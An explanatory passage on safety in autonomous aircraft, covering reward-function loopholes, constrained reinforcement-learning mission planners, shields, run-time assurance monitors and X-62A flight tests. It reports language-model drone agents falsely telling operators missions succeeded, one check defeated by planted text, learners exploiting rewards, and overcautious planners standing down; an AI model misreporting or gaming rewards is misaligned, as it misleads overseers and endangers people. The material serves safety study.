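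Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score. This can happen when a car earns points for progress and the penalty for a crash is too small to cancel them.

Knox and colleagues then asked how much risk each reward would tolerate. They looked for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked score the same:

p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash) = score(parked)

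If the real chance of success is higher than p, driving scores better on average. Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per crash for nine rewards and compared the results with accident rates for human drivers. Even the strictest reward would have favoured driving a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game. The teenager's accident rate is a rough estimate, but it could be far off without changing the conclusion.

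The planner's score fails a similar test, though this calculation isn't in the paper either. Standing down scores about 0.34, nearly all of it for survival. A mission that destroys every target on time but loses every crewed aircraft scores 0.42 before deductions. If it loses no uncrewed aircraft, it still scores higher than standing down unless the crewed aircraft spend more than 80% of the mission within range of defences.

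The constraint on crew survival forbids this trade, but the learner trained on the score alone had no such constraint. After one of three training runs, its plan for one scenario lost at least one crewed aircraft in 192 of 200 test missions. The plan averaged 0.54 points, so the score ranked a near-certain loss well above standing down. In the other two runs, the learner found plans for the same scenario that scored about 0.71 and lost nobody, but in this run it missed them.

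One reason to keep crash penalties small is that a driving agent crashes often early in training. If the penalty is large, the agent may correctly learn that it is too unsafe to drive and never move again. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value as driving improves. With either approach, the final score can include the full penalty.

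More commonly, designers adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done this. The method probably catches the most obvious loopholes, since designers would notice a car driving in circles to collect points. But it fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one set of test conditions, and the reward's effects with other algorithms or in other conditions are unknown.

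### Recent scores in aviation

Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers in autonomous driving paid too little attention to reward design. Recent aviation papers give enough detail to run some of the same checks. The calculations below use numbers from those papers but do not appear in them.

*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) trains software to keep aircraft at least 10 kilometres apart. The score adds 1 point for an arrival, and subtracts 0.5 for each loss of separation and 0.001 for each time step. One loss of separation therefore lowers the score as much as 500 steps of delay. If avoiding another aircraft adds more than 500 steps, flying too close to it scores better.

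A flight that stays clear of all other aircraft but runs out of time after 1,000 steps loses about 1.5 points, 1 for the steps and typically 0.5 for the timeout. If an arrival still earns its point after a loss of separation, a flight that comes too close to other aircraft three times but arrives before the time limit would score higher than the one that stayed clear.

*Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) gives a drone 100 points for reaching its goal in a forest and deducts 20 for leaving the safety boundary, for example by flying much too high or too low. Suppose that leaving the boundary ends the flight and that a drone on the ground scores zero. On these two numbers alone, Knox and colleagues' formula becomes:

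p × 100 − (1 − p) × 20 = 0, so p = 1/6

Flying would score better than staying on the ground even if the drone left the boundary on four flights out of five. The full reward also has terms for speed, height, smoothness and distance from obstacles, which could change this figure considerably, so a designer would need to add them up over typical flights before relying on the figure.

Researchers still choose many of these weights by experiment. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports testing a range of weights and checking whether the software met its success criteria. The designers wanted to tolerate small departures from a route and strongly discourage flight outside the permitted airspace. That ranking is sensible, but the weights still determine how many small departures count as much as one flight outside the airspace.

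*Autonomous UAV Flight Navigation in Confined Spaces* (2025) searched automatically for the weights that gave the highest average reward. If the search compared weighted totals directly, it was partly circular, because increasing the weight on points the drone already earns raises the average without improving the flying. A fixed measure, such as collisions per flight, would avoid this.

Some weights also affect people who have no part in the design. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), a study of air traffic over cities, uses three weights to balance noise, separation between aircraft and energy use. Whoever sets them decides how much separation to give up to reduce noise in the streets below.

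### Repairing a score after flight tests

Sometimes people discover what is missing only when they fly with the system. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes such a case from mock combat on the X-62A research fighter. Before live flights, Shield AI expected its software to win more than 90% of matches when attacking and lose fewer than 10% when defending. It also measured qualities such as smooth control. Safety rules for the exercise included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet between aircraft.

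In early test flights, pilots found that the AI approached the other aircraft too aggressively. They suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training. According to Shield AI, precision and safety improved immediately in later tests. This is the developer's own account, without figures. Shield AI calls the rule a constraint but does not explain whether the software lost points for breaking it or could not break it.

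The rule prescribes how to fly, and Knox and colleagues warn against putting such rules into a reward. They endorse the standard advice to score outcomes and let the system learn how to achieve them. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A limit on closing speed could similarly discourage a manoeuvre that is safer in an unusual situation.

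But Knox and colleagues accept changing a reward when designers learn something new about the task by watching the system. The pilots' complaint seems to be such a case, since winning matches had not captured everything they wanted from an approach. Knox and colleagues would keep the measure of outcomes separate from any hints that help training, and report both scores. Engineers could then see whether a closing-speed rule made the flying safer or only made the aircraft better at following the rule. They would also need to recalculate the exchange rates, because the new term trades off against every other term in the score.

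## Can a learner keep the limits and still do the mission?

Designers can build a safety constraint into the training method instead of the reward. Bagci and colleagues compared six ways of doing this on their military mission planner. They also trained the learner described earlier, which received only the score.

All seven learners had the same task. Before each mission, the policy chose one of 8,640 plans, of which 2,304 amounted to standing down, and the wargame simulator Command: Modern Operations ran the plan. Losing even one crewed aircraft counted as a violation, as did breaking the fuel or airspace rule. Each learner trained on 8,000 missions spread evenly over five scenarios, and the constrained learners had a target violation rate of at most 5%. Bagci and colleagues trained each learner three times with different random numbers, because chance can determine what a learner finds.

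### How training can enforce a limit

The learners train in rounds of 200 missions. After each round, the algorithm compares every result with the prediction of a second network, the critic. It makes plans that beat the prediction more likely and the others less likely. The unconstrained learner does this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small, because 200 missions flown under one policy are poor evidence of how a very different policy would perform.

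PPO-Lagrangian uses the kind of adjustable penalty that Szepesvári recommends:

maximise E[R] − λ × (E[C] − 0.05)

As before, E[R] is the mean reward and E[C] is the violation rate. The algorithm starts the weight λ at 1. After each round, it raises λ if the violation rate exceeded 5% and lowers it otherwise. On the stormy day in the earlier example, λ would have to reach about 5 before the policy began to defer. Nobody has to guess the right weight in advance, but the weight rises only after violations have happened.

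Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) has no penalty. At each update it solves a small problem of its own:

maximise the predicted reward, subject to a predicted violation rate of at most 5% and a distance of at most 0.01 from the current policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The policies within that distance form the trust region, where the predictions should still hold. If no policy in the region meets the 5% cap, the update ignores the reward and only reduces violations.

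FOCOPS, a relative of CPO, calculates the ideal policy for a similar problem, whether or not the network can represent it, and then trains the network to approximate it. ASCPO caps a pessimistic estimate of the violation rate, which includes a margin for the rate's variability.

PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS all cap the average violation rate over the five scenarios. HardNet-PPO, which Bagci and colleagues developed, aims for a rate of at most 5% in every scenario. Five small networks each estimate, from the missions flown so far, how likely each plan is to break a constraint. The policy may choose a plan only if all five estimates are 5% or less, and a final layer sets the probability of every other plan to zero. Standing down is always allowed, and it is the only option at the start of training.

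A learner that flew only approved plans would never find out whether other plans were safe. HardNet-PPO therefore also tries unapproved plans in a scenario, but only while its violations there stay below 5% of its missions there. One violation stops this exploration for about 20 missions.

The algorithm uses the last 2,000 training missions to check the risk estimates. It stops exploring and tightens the approval threshold wherever approved plans broke constraints too often. In one run, 21 of the 400 checking missions in one scenario broke a constraint, so the algorithm lowered the threshold there from 5% to 1.3%. The plan the policy then recommended broke a constraint in 5 of 200 test missions. Bagci and colleagues call the approved plans "certified", but the certificate is based on a learned prediction and is not a proof.

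### What the learners did in the tests

Bagci and colleagues tested every trained policy on 200 new layouts of each scenario, or 3,000 missions per learner. They ran these missions once with the policy's most probable plan, which a planning tool would recommend, and again with plans drawn at random from the policy's probabilities, as a tool might do to offer alternatives. The training column below combines the published totals of the three runs.

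| Learner | Mean reward | Missions deferred | Violations, recommended plans | Violations, sampled plans | Violation rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 0.686 | 0% | 1,325 | 1,286 | 42% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.581 | 27% | 12 | 174 | 14% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, closed routes removed | 0.570 | 20% | 203 | 237 | 12% |
| CPO | 0.497 | 55% | 50 | 153 | 9% |
| FOCOPS | 0.500 | 47% | 12 | 87 | 7% |
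| ASCPO | 0.349 | 95% | 25 | 540 | 21% |
| HardNet-PPO | 0.574 | 26% | 16 | 19 | 4% |

Rewards and deferrals are for recommended plans. A policy that always stood down would earn 0.340.

PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS kept the limits as well as HardNet-PPO did on recommended plans, but less well on sampled plans. A policy can give the highest probability to a safe plan and still give some to dangerous ones, which sampling can then select. HardNet-PPO gives unapproved plans no probability, so sampling made little difference to its results. Part of the gap may come from short training, because the weight in PPO-Lagrangian was still rising at the end of every run, and more missions might have removed some of the dangerous plans. The gap also matters less for an aircraft that always flies the most probable plan.

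HardNet-PPO's options excluded strike routes planned through closed airspace, an advantage the standard methods lacked. Bagci and colleagues therefore gave a second version of PPO-Lagrangian the same advantage. This version never entered closed airspace in the tests, but it still broke a constraint in 203 missions with recommended plans, 192 of them in the Basin Ridge scenario.

In some test runs, the overall violation rate was low but the rate in one scenario was high. After one training run, CPO's recommended plans broke a constraint in 3.4% of test missions, well under the cap. All 34 violations happened in the same scenario, where the rate was 17%. One run of PPO-Lagrangian with closed routes removed had a violation rate of 3.9% overall and 19.5% in Basin Ridge.

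HardNet-PPO earned 0.112 less reward than the unconstrained learner, and nearly all of this loss came from standing down. Counting each scenario in each training run separately gives 15 cases. In ten of them, HardNet-PPO found a plan in which the aircraft flew and achieved something. Its mean reward in those ten cases was 0.690, compared with 0.692 for the unconstrained learner, so keeping the limits reduced reward very little once it had found a workable plan. In the same cases, the unconstrained learner broke a constraint in 733 of 2,000 missions, and HardNet-PPO did so in 16.

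The learners also outperformed a simple fixed rule that sent the aircraft out on almost every mission. The rule earned 0.488 and broke a constraint in 31% of missions. The comparison somewhat favors the learners, because Bagci and colleagues had written the rule for an earlier set of scenarios.

ASCPO hardly learned. Every update started from a policy above the cap, and in most updates no policy within the trust region could meet the cap. It recommended deferral in 95% of missions, while its sampled plans, which were close to random, broke a constraint in 18%. ASCPO was designed for tasks with many steps, so this result does not show how it would perform on them.

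There are two reasons not to use the table to rank the methods. First, the differences in reward between HardNet-PPO and the two versions of PPO-Lagrangian are much smaller than the differences between runs of the same learner. Second, Bagci and colleagues chose some of HardNet-PPO's settings on simplified versions of this task, whereas the published methods ran with their default settings.

The tests also used only the five training scenarios, with defences and targets moved around. In 72 of 105 scenario tests, the policy recommended the same plan for all 200 layouts. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that any of these learners would recognise an unfamiliar danger.

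### When a perfect record means little

Safe and useful plans existed in Basin Ridge and another scenario, Narrow Sea. Counting each scenario in each run as one attempt, the unconstrained learner found such a plan in 3 of its 6 attempts. The five constrained learners other than ASCPO found such a plan in 3 of their 30 attempts and recommended holding back in 23.

The learners had no violations in those tests because they held back. But we can't tell from violations alone whether a learner failed to find a safe way to carry out the mission or whether the scenario had none.

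The training logs show how HardNet-PPO missed the safe plans. In both scenarios, the unconstrained learner reached these plans only after a phase in which about two thirds of its missions broke a constraint, and HardNet-PPO's limit on exploration prevents such a phase. In Basin Ridge, one of its three runs continued to the target in only 58 of 1,200 exploration missions, and 55 of those broke a constraint. Another run did so in only 64 of 1,200, and 54 of those broke a constraint. To show with 95% confidence that a plan's violation rate was 5% or less, HardNet-PPO would have needed to fly that plan at least 59 times without a violation.

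In the third run, HardNet-PPO had the same limit, but its early random choices led it to the safe plan. It then flew to the target in 397 of 400 checking missions without a violation. Bagci and colleagues suspect that early violations also caused the other constrained learners to return to standing down, but have not tested this. They suggest directing exploration at plans whose risk is uncertain, or allowing more training missions.

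A low deferral rate doesn't show that a learner can do the mission either. In Narrow Sea, one run of HardNet-PPO recommended a plan that pressed on in all 200 test missions, broke no constraint and destroyed no target. The plan passed because it was safe, and the risk estimates didn't measure whether it was useful. Bagci and colleagues therefore want testers to report violations, deferrals and mission results together, since counting only violations favours a learner that does nothing.

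Deferring a mission is reliably safe only while the aircraft is on the ground. None of the 14,567 test missions that never launched broke a constraint. Among the 1,695 that launched but never passed the point of commitment, 386 (23%) did. Most of these came from ASCPO's near-random plans, so the rate would probably be lower for a better policy. For the blood aircraft, refusing to take off and turning back halfway still carry different risks, and a designer should not treat both as the safe default.

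When a planning tool returns no plan, it could report whether no safe plan exists or whether none has passed the check yet. The first is a reason to cancel the mission, but the second may only be a reason to run more simulations.

### Learning from measurements instead of violations

HardNet-PPO learns whether a plan is dangerous by flying it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a learner can take bolder actions without such trials. A software shield between the learner and the controls replaces any action it can't show to be safe with a fallback, and it permits more actions as measurements come in.

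Feng and colleagues explain this with a train that must stop before a certain point. The shield allows it to accelerate only if it could do so until the next decision and still brake in time. The distance it needs is:

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

Here v is the speed, T the time between decisions, A the acceleration and B the braking rate. An invented train that is moving at 20 metres per second, decides once a second, and accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 241 metres. If the designers can be sure of only half that braking rate, the shield must allow about 462 metres. Measuring the brakes in service can recover most of the difference without the train ever having to overrun.

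Measurements contain errors, so each new estimate has a small chance of being wrong. The designers limit the total chance of error, and every update uses up part of that limit. The learner can decide when to update and which measurements to combine, but it must decide before seeing their values so that it can't pick the convenient ones. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays within the limit if their model's assumptions hold.

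The method was tested on a simulated variant of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system. The learner flew an aircraft that met an intruder, which might or might not also be using ACAS X to avoid a collision. If it was not, the shield had to plan for the worst case. The shield could allow a gentler manoeuvre once it had established that the intruder was cooperating. The learner trained for 400,000 steps, and the allowed probability of wrong estimates was one in ten million per encounter.

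| Version | Mean score in testing | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 6.7 | 987 | 25 |
| Shield that never updates | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shield that updates from measurements | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |

The updating shield recovered about 95% of the score lost with the fixed shield. In another test, a robot had to cross a river at night by a bridge in an unknown position. It never learned to cross with a fixed shield, but with an updating shield it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. The constrained mission planners lacked this kind of deliberate search.

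Before training starts, experts have to write the model and prove that the shield is safe in it. Of the 32 proofs in Feng and colleagues' case studies, 27 were automatic or nearly so, and an experienced user could complete each of the others in under an hour. The zero crashes also came from simulators that matched the model's assumptions, and real intruders may not match them.

### A drone that allows for its own errors

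An aircraft can also break a rule by straying from its planned path. *The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem on a real quadcopter small enough to fly indoors. People write the rules as logical statements, and the software combines them with an uncertain map to calculate the probability of compliance at each point. A neural network learns from test flights how far the drone tends to stray from its intended position at a given speed, heading and controller setting. The paper calls this "self-doubt".

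The software then averages the probability of compliance over the places where the drone might really end up. A route close to an obstacle can therefore be acceptable at low speed and too risky at high speed. To choose a route, the planner adds up a cost at each point and looks for the lowest total:

cost = −α × log(P) + β × travel time

P is the probability of compliance, and the experiment used α = 2 and β = 1. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.02 for a point with a 99% chance of compliance and 1.39 for one with a 50% chance. It grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. This method still trades rules against time, but unlike a fixed penalty, it makes a near-certain violation outweigh any ordinary saving of time.

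In the experiment, the drone shuttled between two pads past coloured blocks. It had to stay off the red ones, keep its distance from the yellow ones and fly slower than 0.8 metres per second over the green ones. Kohaut and colleagues compared their Constitutional Controller with a planner that had the same rules and map but no estimate of its own errors. Each flew the drone 15 times at each of three fixed speeds, up to one metre per second. The comparison planner always took the short central route and crashed in 11 of its 45 flights, all at the highest speed. The Constitutional Controller changed its route with the speed and completed all 45 flights without a crash. When it could also choose its speed, it slowed down for the green blocks and sped up again afterwards.

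At the middle speed, the comparison planner took the riskier route 15 times and never crashed. The new controller may have avoided that route unnecessarily, but 15 flights are too few to tell. If each flight had a 5% chance of a crash, all 15 would still succeed nearly half the time. Lowering α would make the controller accept the route, so a person still has to decide how much risk a faster flight is worth. Kohaut and colleagues also say that each new condition in the error model may need its own calibration. For example, an outdoor drone would need test flights in wind before its error estimates could be trusted there.

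### Drones that take orders from a language model

Some drones now take instructions in plain language. Tests in 2026 measured whether these drones did the job and whether they followed the rules, but different tests combined the two measures in different ways.

*Fly as Instructed* (2026) reports goal completion and collision avoidance separately for a drone that follows written directions. The drone reached its goal in 83.7% of 521 test episodes and avoided collisions in 86.8%, so it did both in somewhere between 70.5% and 83.7% of episodes. Adding safety training and a method for following the instructions in order raised the goal completion rate from 54.5% to 83.7%. Safety training therefore need not reduce mission success, although the combined gain does not separate the effects of the two additions.

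*Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) measures collisions as a share of all steps, whether or not the mission succeeded, so a drone that hits something in one step of a 200-step mission has a collision rate of 0.5%. *AeroGen* (2026), which has language models write programs for drone missions, uses a stricter measure that counts a run as successful only if the drone completes its task and stays within its altitude, boundary, obstacle and battery limits.

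In *α³-Bench* (2026), Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah gave 17 language models 50 drone missions each, as text conversations with an operator. Several models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on both the task and the safety rules. No aircraft flew, so the scores measure whether a model proposes acceptable actions, not whether a drone could carry them out.

In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) flew drone missions, nearly all in simulation. A language model sent commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point" to a server, which checked them against fixed limits before passing them to the autopilot. The main test covered eleven models and two widely used autopilots. On routine missions, eight models succeeded at least 90% of the time with one autopilot, and seven did with the other.

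These counts left out the instruction to hover for about ten seconds. Only 26 of 110 flights came within two seconds of that time, because the models had no clock. With the hover included, the counts of models that reached 90% fell to one and three. Ramos Silva and Burke also repeated some failed flights after repairing their software, which can only have raised the success rates.

To test the limits, the drone was ordered to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside its permitted zone. It stayed inside the zone in all 110 trials. The models declined the order in 48 trials, and in the other 62 they sent a forbidden command that the server blocked. Limits that the models could not influence held throughout the tests, but a confirmation step that relied on the model's own answer failed when planted text had misled the model.

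The models usually completed the mission even when the server blocked commands under its safety rules. They did so in 22 of the 27 routine flights where it blocked at least one. A fixed script did better on tasks that people could specify in advance, and it passed every mission it flew after the server's faults were repaired. The models were more useful when part of the task had to be worked out during the mission. They succeeded in 37 of 51 trials that required them to find the nearest hospital on a map service, fly there and return.

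Of the 1,037 scored trials, 124 failed, and in half of those the model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded. Some of these false reports stemmed from misleading server messages, such as "success" when the autopilot had accepted a command but the drone had not yet moved. Because the models' reports were unreliable, Ramos Silva and Burke scored every trial from flight records instead.

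## How can a separate system overrule the mission controller?

In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, the server blocked forbidden commands. That is enough for a drone that can hover until it gets an acceptable command. A fixed-wing aircraft keeps moving, so if its controller is steering it into closed airspace, another system has to steer it away.

Run-time assurance provides a second, simpler controller that can overrule the mission controller. An industry standard for this design is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The standards organisation ASTM International approved the edition cited here in July 2021.

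### The five parts

ASTM's design has an untrusted controller, which it calls the complex function, and four trusted parts around it.

| Part | What it does | On the blood flight |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Flies the mission | The trained policy |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use it | Compares each satellite position with the aircraft's speed and heading |
| Safety monitor | Detects that a limit is near and selects who flies | Compares the position with a map of closed airspace |
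| Switch | Passes on commands from one source at a time | Connects either the policy or the recovery function to the controls |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Turns away from the boundary |

The complex function can be any component not developed to accepted aviation practices, such as a neural network or a part from the car industry. In ASTM's example of a ground collision avoidance system, the complex function is the human pilot, who is licensed but may still become disoriented or incapacitated.

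The input manager rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees. It also compares independent measurements, so it could reject a satellite position that jumps five kilometres in a second while the airspeed stays the same.

The safety monitor uses two boundaries. The aircraft must never cross the outer one. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the recovery function takes over from the mission controller, and it must be set far enough inside the outer boundary for the aircraft to recover in time.

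Suppose the blood aircraft is flying at 30 metres per second straight towards closed airspace, and the safety system takes two seconds to react. The aircraft covers 60 metres in that time. A turn with the wings banked at 30 degrees has a radius of about 160 metres, so the aircraft gets another 160 metres closer before it is flying parallel to the boundary. The threshold must be at least 220 metres from the boundary, before allowing for wind or the time needed to roll into the turn. ASTM requires designers to account for every such delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

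Once the recovery function has brought the aircraft back inside the threshold, the monitor can return control to the policy. If the recovery function can only keep the aircraft within the outer bounds, it stays in control. If the aircraft crosses the outer bounds, the run-time assurance system has failed.

The system protects the aircraft only where two conditions hold: some monitor can detect the problem, and some recovery function can deal with it. ASTM writes this coverage as an intersection:

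coverage = (situations some monitor covers) ∩ (situations some recovery function covers)

The blood aircraft might detect the rock ahead but be unable to turn away in a valley narrower than its turning circle. The designers would have to add another recovery function, such as a steep climb, or keep the aircraft out of such valleys. Run-time assurance can therefore restrict the mission even on flights where it never intervenes.

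### Why the design appeals to certifiers

Aviation authorities normally want evidence that engineers developed each piece of software with a rigour that matches the harm its failure could cause. For a neural network, this evidence may be unobtainable or too expensive. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* how run-time assurance avoids this problem. They belonged to the group that revised the standard, and their employers included the FAA and Boeing.

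The applicant first works out what level of assurance the complex function's job would require, which is the highest level if a failure could be catastrophic. The monitor, switch and other trusted parts must meet that level, but the complex function need not. Only the simple parts need full verification, and engineers can later replace the neural network with fewer changes to the certification.

The idea predates modern machine learning. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to the Simplex architecture of 1998, which the computer scientist Lui Sha later described as "using simplicity to control complexity". The recovery function can be simple because it has much less to do. On the blood aircraft, for example, it has to turn the aircraft away from a boundary but doesn't have to find the hospital. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that a recovery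 function need not match the advanced controller's capabilities, as long as it can maintain or restore safety.

The quality of the complex function still matters. Suppose the policy heads for a catastrophe once in every 100 flight hours, and the designers want at most one catastrophe in a billion hours. The safety system may then fail in only one rescue out of ten million:

1/100 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

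If the policy needed rescuing only once in 10,000 hours, one failure in 100,000 rescues would be acceptable. These numbers are invented, but they support ASTM's advice not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

### Handing control back to a pilot

The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes the "safety trips" on the X-62A, the research fighter that Shield AI's software flew in mock combat. The trips monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers proved this switching system in the late 1990s, more than two decades before the aircraft had AI pilots.

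Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that a safety trip can be disconcerting because the aircraft still seems to be heading for trouble at first, then slowly recovers. Gray called the AI agents "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated all of their test flights as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. The school had upgraded the aircraft's computers for the AI but had not changed the safety trips.

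The safety trips also made testing faster. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, reported on 12 flights by AI agents in December 2022. Engineers could change an agent after seeing its flight data and fly it again within hours, without raising new airworthiness questions. An official on the project gave the trips much of the credit.

In 2023, learned agents flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, which would be very hard if each change needed full verification. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, but Kohler does not give the number of automatic trips, so we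 can't tell how often the agents came near a limit.

These flights are good evidence that people can test an unverified controller with little added risk. They are weaker evidence for uncrewed aircraft, because each trip ends with a person on board taking control. The blood aircraft would need a recovery function that could finish the flight or at least land.

### Blending two commands

With a switch, the mission controller has full authority until the threshold is reached, then loses all of it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more gradual method, Guardrails, which mixes the mission controller's command with a safe one. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

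Guardrails needs a number, h, that measures how far the aircraft is from breaking a safety constraint. If h is zero or more, the aircraft is within its limits. For a minimum altitude:

h = altitude − minimum altitude

When there are several constraints, h is the smallest of their margins. The designers first have to put the margins on comparable scales, since 100 feet of altitude and 100 seconds to a boundary are not equally safe.

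An aircraft can have a positive h, for example by being 500 feet above its minimum altitude, and still be in a dive too steep to pull out of in time. Guardrails therefore also needs a backup manoeuvre. On the X-62A, this was a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever was shorter. A quadcopter can brake to a hover. An earlier version of the method stopped one flying at over 100 kilometres per hour before it reached a virtual fence.

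During the flight, the software repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, which includes its position, altitude, attitude and rate of roll. It then calculates a second margin:

h_I = the smaller of (the lowest h during the simulated manoeuvre) and (the margin h_b at its end)

The margin h_b shows whether the backup manoeuvre ends somewhere the aircraft can stay safe indefinitely by continuing it. If h_I is zero or more, the aircraft could start the backup now and never break a constraint. The safe set is all the states for which this is true.

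The command that reaches the aircraft is a weighted average:

k = (1 − λ) × k_desired + λ × k_backup

λ = exp(−β × max(0, h_I))

Here k_desired is the command from the pilot or AI, k_backup is the command from the backup manoeuvre, and λ is the backup's share. The designers choose β, which sets how late the backup comes in. If the margin is in seconds, two invented values of β give these shares:

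| Margin h_I | Backup's share, β = 0.5 | Backup's share, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.7% | Practically 0% |
| 5 seconds | 8% | Practically 0% |
| 2 seconds | 37% | 2% |
| 1 second | 61% | 14% |
| 0 seconds | 100% | 100% |

The separate system intervenes early and gradually if β is small, but leaves the pilot or AI almost free until the last moment if β is large. Choosing β is therefore another way to balance the mission against safety.

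### Why the aircraft stays in the safe set

At the edge of the safe set, h_I is zero, so the backup's share is 100% and the desired command has no effect. The set is defined so that the backup keeps the aircraft within its limits from there. A second later, the aircraft is further along the same path and the rest of the path is still safe, so the aircraft is still in the set.

Further inside the set, the pilot or AI can steer towards the edge, but its share of the command falls to zero as the aircraft reaches it. Singletary and colleagues prove that the aircraft never leaves the set if it starts inside it and the model used in the simulation is correct. The proof holds for any desired command that meets a mild smoothness condition, whether it comes from a good pilot, a badly trained neural network or someone trying to break the limits.

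Averaging can still produce strange commands. If the pilot's command would take the aircraft right of an obstacle and the backup's would take it left, an equal mixture may send it straight at the obstacle. As the aircraft loses margin, the backup's share rises until the left turn dominates. The proof covers this case, but the flight may be less comfortable than under either command alone.

Many similar systems search for the safe command closest to the desired one by solving an optimisation problem many times a second. Guardrails needs only the simulated manoeuvre and the average, so it is practical for aircraft models that would be too complicated for some of the alternatives.

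### Flight tests against a pilot

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew 14 test points over five flights and tried to push through the limits. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first time a controller based on control barrier functions had flown on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

The first limit restricted load factor, the force on the pilot and aircraft as a multiple of normal gravity (g), to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick and commanded much more than 4 g, but the software capped the command at 4 g. It did not use the blending rule for this constraint.

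The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them. The backup's share of control never reached 100%, so the pilot always kept some. When the pilot turned away from a limit, the backup's share fell quickly.

To test the position limit, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, a virtual boundary. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary. For about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side, but Guardrails held the aircraft on its course.

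Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot approached the geofence while descending towards the altitude floor. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 75 degrees to keep it out of the forbidden area. The pilot flew away, turned back and flew at the boundary again with the nose down. The pilot then pulled up sharply at the floor, and Guardrails allowed the climb but limited the commanded load to 4 g.

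A level turn at a 75-degree bank requires about 3.9 g by the paper's formula, so the load limit left almost no room for a tighter level turn. If staying inside the geofence had required one, the aircraft could not have kept all three limits. The software therefore has to predict the backup manoeuvre well before the aircraft reaches the boundary.

In the altitude test, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as the backup's share of control rose and fell while the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. Guardrails also became active rather far from the floor. Singletary and colleagues say a more aggressive blend or backup would reduce the bouncing, but they prioritized leaving the pilot enough control near the limit. They plan to look for a blend that does both.

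### What counts as keeping a limit?

Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails satisfied the constraints in every test, but elsewhere they describe minor safety violations, in which the measured load factor briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. These descriptions can both be right, because the software's command stayed within 4 g even when the aircraft's measured load factor did not.

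Under ASTM's definitions, the result depends on what the 4 g limit was for. If it was an outer bound, exceeding it even slightly means the safety system failed. If it was a trigger threshold set below a higher bound, the gap between the two is meant to absorb a small overshoot. A tester needs to decide before the flight which kind of limit it is and how large and how long an overshoot can be, because deciding afterwards would make it too easy to call any small violation acceptable.

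Guardrails' model assumes that the load factor approaches the commanded value smoothly and never passes it. Under that assumption, capping the command at the limit guarantees that the aircraft stays within it. The real aircraft responded in a more complicated way, so it overshot the limit despite the cap.

Singletary and colleagues accepted this in exchange for a simpler design. They suggest two remedies: capping the command at a slightly lower value, or using a better model and treating the load factor limit like the altitude limit. The first is easy but makes the aircraft somewhat less manoeuvrable. If the software limited commands to 3.7 g instead of 4 g, the aircraft's tightest level turn at a given speed would be about 9% wider, so it would have to start turning away from a geofence sooner.

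### How far the guarantee reaches

The model behind the proof treats the aircraft as a single point, leaves out wind and changes in airspeed, and assumes that the nose always points in the direction of travel. Each simplification can matter near a limit. If a wind of 10 metres per second were blowing the blood aircraft towards the closed airspace, the 220 metres it needed in the earlier example would grow to about 330. A monitor designed for still air would start the turn too late.

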